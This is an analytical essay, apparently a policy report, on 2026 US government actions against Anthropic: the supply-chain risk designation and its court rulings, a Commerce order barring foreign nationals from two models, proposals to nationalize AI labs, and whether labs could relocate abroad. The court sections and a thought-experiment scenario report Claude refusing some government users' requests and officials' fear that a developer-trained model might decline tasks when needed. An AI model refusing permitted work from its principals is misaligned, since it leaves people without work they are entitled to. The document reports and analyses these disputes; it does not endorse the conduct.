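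Much of her judgment concerns how little control Anthropic has over Claude Gov once it runs on a military system. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the model does not change by itself. To alter it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. The two prohibitions were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

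Lin thought the government distrusted Anthropic because of the company's public statements. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

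Lin relied on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in his announcement. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here," which he would be unlikely to write to someone he suspected of sabotage.

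The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the government also claimed that Anthropic could secretly alter a model even after agreeing to the Pentagon's terms. She inferred that the company could not have avoided the measures by giving in. That inference is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which offered to spare Anthropic the measures if it agreed. Her stronger point is that the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years and found no risk in them until the disagreement became public.

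Lin also ruled that Hegseth had denied Anthropic a hearing before he acted, that the company was not an "adversary" under Section 3252, and that the law did not let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government admitted procedural errors. Lin also ruled against most of the agencies that had carried out the president's order, but she rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

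### The D.C. Circuit's decision

FASCSA cases go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Lin could not rule on the second designation. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the February ultimatum.

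On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, opens with how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make chemical weapons. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Together with the dispute over the overseas operation, this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, and the majority thought this uncertainty amply supported the designation.

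The refusals are weaker evidence than they appear. The one Lin describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. But the majority was concerned with what Anthropic could do to the next model. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," so a defense system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage," for example if Claude had learned not to operate an autonomous weapon.

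The legal question depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA. The word ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so Anthropic argued that it must mean something similarly hostile. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority instead gave the word its plain meaning, under which a supplier's motive is irrelevant. On that reading, training Claude to refuse tasks is manipulation. Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions," according to RedState. The list gives some support to both readings because it includes sabotage, which implies bad intent, and data extraction, which many companies do with good intentions.

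This reading let the majority avoid a direct conflict with Lin. Section 3252 refers to an adversary and FASCSA refers to any person, so FASCSA could cover a company that section 3252 does not.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. On due process, the majority held that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and that the need was urgent. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received the formal determination on March 19, 16 days after Hegseth signed it. On free speech, the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered materially, but found "no causal connection" between the two, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In the majority's view, Hegseth acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

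The record contains some evidence for each court's view. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the majority. But Amodei had already published a long essay and given an interview on the subject by then, and Michael probably would not have complained about the press in his memorandum if only the contract mattered. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the Pentagon would have dropped Anthropic anyway, but went much further because of the publicity.

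Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, dissented. She thought the majority had interpreted the law far too broadly. Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and she did not believe it also meant to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She described the choice contractors would now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

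The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer extends her point to other industries. It asks whether a logistics company is now a supply-chain risk if it will not send employees into a war zone without protection, or whether a cloud provider is one if it cuts off customers who don't pay. A court might well say no, because FASCSA applies to information technology and the official must still show that the exclusion is necessary. But the majority apparently spent little time on Anthropic's argument that milder measures were available, and the necessity requirement will not restrain officials if courts don't check closely that it has been met.

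Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, telling the court that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of November 20, when Morse wrote.

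Until it does, both rulings apply to contractors, who may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it for other customers. The National Law Review advises them to treat the FASCSA order as binding and to look for indirect uses of Claude, such as software from another supplier that contains it.

### The June order on foreign nationals

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was much simpler than the Pentagon's measures and had a more immediate effect on customers.

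American export law already restricts what people may share with foreigners inside the United States. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export, and her employer may need a license before showing her the code. The rule covers source code and technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. It exempts US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, and it does not apply to published information.

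A company can comply with the rule on deemed exports fairly easily when the secret is a chip design, because it knows its engineers' nationalities and can restrict their access to files. Barring foreigners from using an AI model requires the company to know the nationality of every user. The ordinary rule on deemed exports also would not obviously apply, since a customer who asks Claude a question sees the answer but never the weights or the code.

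AI companies normally have an email address, a payment card and a rough location for each customer, but none of these establishes citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because millions of foreign nationals live in the United States. Many people also use Claude through another company's software. A bank in New York, for example, might have one contract with Anthropic and thousands of employees from dozens of countries, whose names Anthropic has never seen. Because the government can impose civil penalties even for accidental export violations, turning off both models for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

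Anthropic could in principle have checked identities, as banks do when they open accounts. But it would have had to build the system, persuade its business customers to check their own staff, and wait while they did. That would probably have taken longer than the 18 days before Commerce lifted the order on June 30.

A ban by nationality also disrupts work inside a lab. Unless the government makes an exception for employees, foreign researchers can't test or improve the model they helped to build, and foreign engineers can't use it to write code. A company can apply for licenses or divide its teams by citizenship, but both take time, and dividing teams separates people who share tacit knowledge. The disruption would be large at American labs because they employ many foreign researchers. Even employees whose work isn't interrupted might wonder whether the next order will last longer, and recruits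 might stay away, as they did from German universities after 1933, though 18 days is hardly long enough to have such an effect.

There is some case for controlling access, because a model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to foreign intelligence services. Guarding the weights makes little sense if those services can use the model for a monthly fee. However, nationality is a crude test because it excludes a Canadian doctor but not an American criminal, and a foreign agent can borrow an American's account.

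This kind of order would also have been harder for Anthropic to challenge in court than the Pentagon's. Anthropic won in California partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review, leaving companies mostly with constitutional claims. Even a successful lawsuit might have come too late to help much. Lin issued her March injunction in 17 days, which is extremely fast for a court. At the same speed, a suit filed on June 12 would have produced a ruling on June 29, one day before the order ended.

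### What the measures cost

Anthropic feared that the Pentagon's measures, if they all remained in force, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. More than 100 business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic made these claims in a lawsuit, where it had reason to stress the damage, but the government did not dispute the customers' reactions. In April the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

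The most damaging measures, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all commerce, lasted just 27 days, from February 27 to March 26. Only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic continued, and the Pentagon was a small customer. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.12% of the $81 billion annual rate that Anthropic's revenue had reached by October.

A similar calculation puts a limit on the cost of the June order. At October's rate, 18 days of Anthropic's entire revenue would be

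$$\$81\ \text{billion} \times \frac{18}{365} \approx \$4\ \text{billion}.$$

The real loss must have been much smaller, because revenue was lower in June and the order covered only two models. This calculation leaves out any customers who may have moved to competitors and stayed there.

An effect on the pace of development is even harder to find. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's order, and had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June. The amount of money the company raised that year suggests that the measures did not deter investors. Anthropic might have grown even faster without them, but nobody can observe that. Even if all its research had stopped for the 18 days of the June order, the delay would have been less than a tenth of the American lead over China, and the other American labs would have continued their work.

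The government soon wanted Anthropic's newer models. By April, officials from several agencies were discussing Mythos with the company, and, according to press reports cited in Lin's judgment, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. The government's need for the company's next model may also have limited the damage from the dispute, by giving officials a reason not to ruin the company.

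### Ordinary decisions or a warning?

One can read these measures as ordinary decisions by a buyer and a regulator. The Pentagon wanted a product without restrictions, and when Anthropic refused, it turned to other suppliers. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers. War with Iran was imminent, and it was not foolish to worry that a model might refuse an order. The June order affected two models and ended in less than three weeks. Anthropic got hearings, published judgments and an injunction, none of which Manus could hope for in China.

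This account explains the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop Anthropic's suppliers and customers from dealing with the company at all. A buyer who dislikes a seller's terms does not normally forbid everyone else to trade with the seller, and the government had trouble finding a law that allowed such a ban.

The episodes are worrying mainly because they happened so quickly. Hegseth banned commerce with Anthropic three days after his ultimatum. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day, some before anyone had signed a legal document, and within a week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and many others had followed. If the cloud companies had obeyed Hegseth's announcement just as promptly, Anthropic could have been without most of its compute for almost four weeks before Lin intervened. They evidently did not, and a company that large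 would probably have fought for a clearer order before abandoning a customer worth billions. But a lab cannot count on its suppliers to do this, because they also earn money from the government and have no duty to take the lab's side.

The June order is better evidence of how vulnerable a lab is, because it actually caused a shutdown. Commerce made a rule that the company could obey only by shutting off two frontier models for customers around the world. It did not need to send anyone to a data center or seize any chips. It could make the same kind of rule about another lab's models, or about several labs at once, and keep it in place for longer. American AI development has a seven-month lead and would still be ahead after a few 18-day interruptions like this one, but a similar ban lasting half a year would use up most of that lead.

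## Proposals to nationalize American AI companies

None of the government's measures against Anthropic changed who owns the company. Some politicians and writers want the US government to own part or all of each leading AI lab. Those who mainly want the public to share the profits tend to ask for a small stake, while those who want the state to influence what the labs build ask for half or more.

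### From a tenth to the whole

The model for a small stake is the US government's August 2025 deal with the American chipmaker Intel, in which it acquired 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. Most of this was grant money that Intel already expected to receive for chip factories, so the company gave up new shares and got little in exchange. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It said it wanted to keep advanced chipmaking in the country and give taxpayers a return.

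The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with an AI lab. The government owes the labs no large grants that it could convert into shares, so it would need new funding to buy a stake. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion. A tenth of the company would therefore cost $96.5 billion, nearly eleven times the price of the Intel stake.

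In the first half of 2026, President Trump spoke favorably of a government stake in AI companies, which he described as a kind of partnership with the public. Officials disagreed about the form it should take, according to *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, an AFP report published by TAG24. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. They had not settled the question by June.

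The labs have encouraged the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched it to Trump, and in April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. OpenAI and Anthropic lose money and need to raise enormous sums, so they may see an advantage in the government profiting when they do well.

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A company that reached that level later would owe the tax then. The companies would pay in shares, which a government fund would hold. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions it considered harmful. The government would also get as many board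 seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

Sanders argues that the public should share the wealth from AI because the companies built it from the collective knowledge of humanity. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, he said he also wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

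He estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and would pay out 5 percent a year, which is about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If half the stock is worth $7 trillion, the companies that owe the tax must be worth about $14 trillion. Half of Anthropic would make up only 7 percent of the fund. Most of the rest would presumably come from companies such as Google and Microsoft, so the government would acquire half of Google's search business along with half of its AI lab.

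The payments might also weaken the government's control. Labs that lose money don't pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell some of its shares every year or rely on dividends from the older companies. If it sold shares in the labs, it would lose votes there.

Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns no more than 10 percent of any listed company. AFP gave his bill virtually no chance of passing Congress.

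The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further and argues for full public ownership. Under Sanders's plan, private investors would keep half the votes, so they could deadlock the board, and they would keep pressing for profits. Full ownership would remove both problems, but the government would have to pay all of a lab's bills. Ackerman's proposal lacks the legislative detail of the Sanders bill.

### The Defense Production Act

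A president unwilling to wait for Congress would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president should read the act carefully. But Congress has dropped the parts of it that such a president would want most.

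| Part of the act | What it covers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Priority for government orders; compulsory contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities | In force |
| Title II | Requisition of private property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| Title III | Loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | In force |
| Titles IV–VI | Wages, prices, labor disputes and credit | No longer in force |
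| Title VII | Information from companies; voluntary agreements with industry | In force |

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to act. The government can require a company to fill government orders first, which it does routinely. It can also make a company accept a contract, and allocate services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Nobody knows how broadly courts would interpret that power. A broad reading might let a president assign a cloud company's chips to whichever lab he preferred.

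How much the government could demand from a lab probably depends on whether it asks for an existing product or a new one. If it wanted a model the lab already sells, but without the usual limits on customer use, the government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and the lab could argue that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government.

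An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. The act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and courts are skeptical when officials find sweeping powers in vague laws. The lab could also argue that training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment, though the law on this is unsettled. But a company that ignores an order risks criminal penalties, so it would probably have to comply under protest and challenge the order in court. Even a legally doubtful threat, like the one the Pentagon made to Anthropic in February, can therefore be effective.

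Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the likelier route to a government stake. In July 2025 the Pentagon used it to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the law does not explicitly authorize buying shares. The bill it describes would allow such purchases but keep the government's holding below 15 percent. The government could invest only if a company could not raise private money on reasonable terms, and it would have to sell as soon as that was commercially feasible. Anthropic could hardly qualify, because it has raised money so easily. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by August.

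Most of the act is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times. It lapsed from October to November 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law, moved that date to December 11. Trump signed the law on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he used Title III again on October 22, this time for oil production.

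If Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse in December, a few sections would remain in force because they have no expiry date. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists these sections, which include the rules on voluntary agreements and foreign investment. None of them would let the president order a lab to supply a model.

### The steel mills

None of the act's remaining provisions lets the president take over a company. The Supreme Court considered whether the president can do so without authorization from Congress in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

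In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running despite an imminent strike by the steelworkers' union. The companies' managers continued to run the mills, but for the government. No law authorized the seizure, so Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The companies sued, and on June 2, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

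Courts usually judge presidential power by the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against what Congress wants. Truman's seizure was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to make such seizures in labor disputes.

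A president who seized an AI lab on his own authority would probably be in the same position, since Congress once allowed requisition and then let that power lapse. His lawyers could answer that Congress did not forbid requisition by letting the power lapse, and that it has said nothing about AI labs. That would put the case in the uncertain middle category. He would still need to explain why a lab should be easier to seize than a steel mill in wartime.

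One remaining seizure law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military supplies, but he must pay fair compensation. The law was written for factories, and it applies only to goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use. No court has decided whether it could cover a frontier model, which a lab sells to millions of civilians.

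*Youngstown* would not protect the labs from Congress. If Congress passed a law to nationalize them, the main dispute would be over the price.

### The price of half a lab

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. At the valuation AP gives, half of Anthropic would cost

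$$0.5 \times \$965\ \text{billion} = \$482.5\ \text{billion}.$$

The Pentagon's entire budget request for the Defense Production Act in fiscal 2027 was $30.4 billion, about a sixteenth as much.

The government would owe this $482.5 billion if it took half of every investor's shares. It could instead make the company issue as many new shares as already existed and give them to the government for free. Investors would keep all their shares, but each would be worth half as much, so they would again lose $482.5 billion. If the government bought the new shares at the market price, it would pay twice as much, $965 billion, because the money would go into the company and double its value.

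A court would probably adjust the headline valuation. Investors in a private company usually buy preferred shares, which have rights that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares tends to overstate the company's value. But half the votes bring a great deal of control, and buyers often pay extra for that. Lab valuations also change so quickly that a few months could alter the bill by tens of billions of dollars.

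The government's own threats might lower the price it would pay for a lab. Courts ignore a fall in value that the taking itself causes, so officials cannot announce a seizure, wait for investors to panic and then pay less. But if a lab had already spent a year fighting bans and investigations, its owners would have trouble proving how much of the loss the seizure caused.

The government could also take a lab's assets rather than its shares. It would have to pay for weights and code as well as hardware, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets. A temporary seizure would be cheaper, but in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the government had to cover some of the losses of a mine it had run for less than six months. A frontier lab's losses could include very large compute bills.

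### A tax or a taking?

The Sanders plan is designed to avoid this expense by calling the transfer a tax. The government does not compensate people for the taxes they pay, so it would pay nothing for half of Anthropic. If a court decided that the transfer was a taking, the government would owe about $7 trillion for the whole fund, roughly as much as it spends in a year.

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, thinks the levy is clearly a taking. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, he argues that a tax normally falls on income or the value of property, while this one transfers the property itself and the power to control it. If calling the transfer a tax were enough to make it legal, he argues, Congress could take over a house by demanding a one-time tax payable in rights to use the land. He also argues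 that it doesn't matter that Sanders would take only half, citing *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of her roof for cable equipment.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is an even closer precedent. To support raisin prices, a program required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. The Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds.

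The best reply is that courts hardly ever treat a tax as a taking. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific* (1916), the Supreme Court said the Fifth Amendment does not limit the power to tax, except where a supposed tax is so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. A high rate alone does not meet that standard. The top estate tax rate was 77 percent from 1941 to 1976, and heirs might have to sell shares in a family company to pay it. Congress could therefore tax each AI company at half its value, payable in cash or stock. Few labs could raise the cash, so the government would end up with most of the same shares.

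That version would have to overcome a different constitutional rule. Congress must divide "direct" taxes other than income taxes, including taxes on property, among the states by population. Dividing a tax on a few Californian companies this way would be impractical. Supporters could argue that the levy is an excise on the business of selling AI, since a company owes it only after reaching $200 million in AI sales. A court might still decide that a tax on stock is a tax on property.

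Somin probably has the better argument against the bill as Sanders has presented it. A government that only wants revenue doesn't need voting shares or board seats, and Sanders openly wants control. Non-voting shares would make the levy look more like a tax, but the public would then have no say in what the labs build.

Somin thinks Trump's method is less obviously unconstitutional. The administration has used subsidies, regulatory pressure and export taxes to persuade companies to hand over shares, and a company that formally agrees has a weaker claim that the government took its shares. He objects to this method too, and warns Sanders's supporters that a president they dislike would eventually control whatever the government acquired. The Senate could reject that president's nominees to the commission, but the president would still choose whom to nominate.

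### Would the staff stay?

The US government can buy or take a lab's shares, chips and files, but the Constitution forbids it to force researchers to keep working for the lab. Drawing on several years of technical work at a frontier lab, jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a takeover would fail for this reason.

The argument is that labs have no reliable recipe for building models, and an experiment may fail for reasons that take weeks to find. Few people can find these reasons, and their knowledge is largely tacit. Many of the most important ones are already rich and chose their employer partly for its mission, so the government could not easily keep them with higher pay. Meta paid tens of millions of dollars each for leading researchers and still did not catch up with the other top American labs, which suggests that a good team is worth more than its members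 separately.

In the scenario that follows, the government first wins access to an existing model, but rivals overtake it within a quarter. The government then demands the newest model and finds that it refuses some military tasks. After a legal fight, the lab has to retrain it. Staff stop working late and spend more time on paperwork to protect themselves, so the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with safety researchers. Managers reorganize their teams, which delays other projects.

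Investors then worry that the government might take what they have paid for. The lab has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of compute and can no longer raise the money easily. The government guarantees its debts in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which staff without security clearances can't do. Customers notice that the models are falling behind and leave. By the end, the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

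The essay acknowledges that this is a thought experiment. In an early step of its scenario, investors take fright when a lab fights publicly with the government, but in reality they kept funding Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model, though, so its experience is weak evidence of what researchers would do if the government took control.

The number of researchers who leave would also depend on how many labs the government takes. If it seized only Anthropic, researchers could join OpenAI or Google without leaving California. If it seized all the American labs at once, researchers would have to work for the government, emigrate or leave frontier research. More of them would probably stay at their labs, but the labs would no longer compete with each other, and competition is one reason they work so fast.

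### Wars, bombs and rubber

American governments have successfully directed difficult technical work before. The Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project required new industries to produce uranium and plutonium, at a cost no private company could have justified. It also depended on tacit knowledge, much of it held by European émigrés.

Part of the Manhattan Project's success came from leaving experts in charge. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant. The Army wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to become officers, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the laboratory remained civilian. Very few scientists resigned in protest. The best known, Joseph Rotblat, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not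 close to building a bomb.

The synthetic rubber program is a better precedent for public ownership. Japan captured most of the world's rubber plantations in 1942, and the American government responded by paying for dozens of factories, which it owned and private companies ran. The companies shared patents and research results. Output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from almost nothing in 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. The government sold most of the factories to private companies in 1955.

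These programs show that state control does not by itself drive away good people or slow them down. But the scientists knew they were at war and broadly shared the government's aim. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of its safety policies might feel very differently about a government that had seized the company to remove them. The bomb project and the rubber factories also had fairly clear goals and a single main customer, whereas AI labs must keep improving their products for millions of users.

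State direction could speed up AI work most by combining the labs' compute. At the end of 2025, the five leading American labs together used about three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone. For OpenAI, a merger would have immediately added about as much compute as a year of growth at the rate of the world's total stock. The merged lab could also avoid repeating experiments that one of the labs had already done. In practice it would gain less, because much of the compute serves customers and code written for Google's chips doesn't run unchanged on Nvidia's. Staff would also lose time during the merger.

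Nationalized labs might resemble Los Alamos if the government took them over during a war that most researchers supported, and if it paid well and kept the labs' managers in place. A hostile takeover of one lab in peacetime would probably go more the way jhallard expects.

### Foreign customers

State ownership might also drive away foreign customers. A German manufacturer that uses an American model may send it engineering plans and internal emails. If the US government had a seat on the lab's board, the manufacturer could fear that officials would read them or cut off its access during a trade dispute. The order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down two models, has already shown that access can disappear suddenly. Foreign customers could switch to open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

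Similar predictions have failed before. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, analysts expected American cloud companies to lose tens of billions of dollars in foreign sales, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google still dominate the European cloud market. Customers seem willing to accept considerable risk for a better product, and state ownership would worry them most if it also made the product worse.

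Even a modest loss of customers would be expensive for the new owner. If a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from abroad and half of those customers left, the lab would lose about $10 billion a year, based on October's annualized revenue of $81 billion. A small stake without board seats, like the government's stake in Intel, would probably cause much less alarm.

### Control without a takeover

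The US government could gradually acquire influence over AI labs through military contracts, reporting duties and security clearances, and may never need to seize one. The labs might accept each step because it brought money or prevented something worse.

The government could nationalize an AI lab quickly in a financial crisis. In September 2008, when the insurance company AIG was close to bankruptcy, the government lent it $85 billion in return for a stake of nearly 80 percent. The next year the government acquired about 61 percent of General Motors in a rescue. Both companies needed the money, so the government did not have to seize them. An AI lab that could not pay for the compute it had ordered would be in a similar position, and its suppliers would press for a rescue because they would lose money too. The government later sold its shares in AIG and General Motors, but it might be more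 reluctant to give up a frontier lab.

jhallard also gives a technical reason to expect gradual control, which the post calls "nationalization by patience." The labs are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, they will depend less on researchers who can quit and more on a small group of executives, whom governments know how to influence through board seats, regulation and the threat of personal liability. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may fall apart under government pressure, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much more like an ordinary defense contractor.

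On this view, a government that wants control of the frontier should wait until the labs depend less on their staff, because acting earlier would damage the labs. But it is uncertain how soon the labs can do without their best researchers, and officials who fear China or an election may not wait. Automation would also make an outright seizure more tempting, because a lab that needed few people would consist mainly of chips, weights and code, and guarding a data center is far easier than getting researchers to do good work under state control.

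## Whether an American AI company could move abroad

The owners of an American lab might want to move it abroad before the government took control of it. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop them under existing laws, without asking Congress, and probably would.

The essay considers a lab that has lost faith in the government because democracy is eroding, officials have attacked the lab as they attacked Anthropic, or regulation has become too restrictive. If such a lab can't move abroad, it also can't win concessions by threatening to.

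### What a full exit would have to move

If a lab moved its head office to Munich but kept renting chips in Virginia, the US government could still cut it off by ordering Amazon or Google to stop serving it. Redwood Research therefore considers only a full exit, in which the company moves its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, out of the government's reach.

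Moving the chips is even harder than the essay suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Amazon would not ship its servers to Germany because a customer wanted to move there. The lab would have to find other chips abroad, and at the end of 2025 Anthropic alone was using compute equal to nearly two-fifths of the total AI compute outside the United States and China.

### Export controls

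The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the United States, and for which destinations. The rules apply even if a company sells nothing, so shipping its own servers from Texas to Norway counts as an export. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Ordinary export rules might not stop an American AI company from moving to an allied country. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 targeted China and let companies ship to most allies without a license. To block such a move, the Commerce Department would have to extend the controls, which it can do quickly and without a vote in Congress.

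The US government also claims control over many chips made abroad with American equipment or software. In 2020 it used this rule to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC's factories. Redwood Research expects the government to threaten an emigrating lab's suppliers in the same way. The lab could keep running the chips it had, but it would soon fall behind competitors whose compute was doubling every seven to nine months.

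The argument is weaker for model weights. Redwood Research asserts that moving a lab's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but critics reply that no general export rule covers weights. The Biden administration issued one for the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A lab that copied its weights to Munich before any new rule was issued would probably not have broken export law. However, the Commerce Department can restrict particular models quickly, as its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models showed.

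A lab might also argue that weights are speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that export controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court decided it. The argument is weaker for weights, because people can read and discuss source code but can hardly do the same with trillions of numbers.

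### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the usual basis for American sanctions. It allows the president to freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If Anthropic tried to wire $10 billion to a German company for a data center, the president could order Anthropic's bank to stop the payment, because the German company has an interest in it. The maximum prison sentence for violating the act is again 20 years.

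The act has several limits, and they would affect a departing lab in different ways:

| Limit | Effect on a departing lab |
|---|---|
| The president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad | He would have to explain why an American company's decision to leave is a foreign threat |
| A foreigner must have an interest in the property | Easy to meet once the lab has foreign investors, landlords or banks |
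| The president may not block ordinary travel | Staff could leave |
| He may not block exports of "information or informational materials" | The lab could claim that this covers weights |
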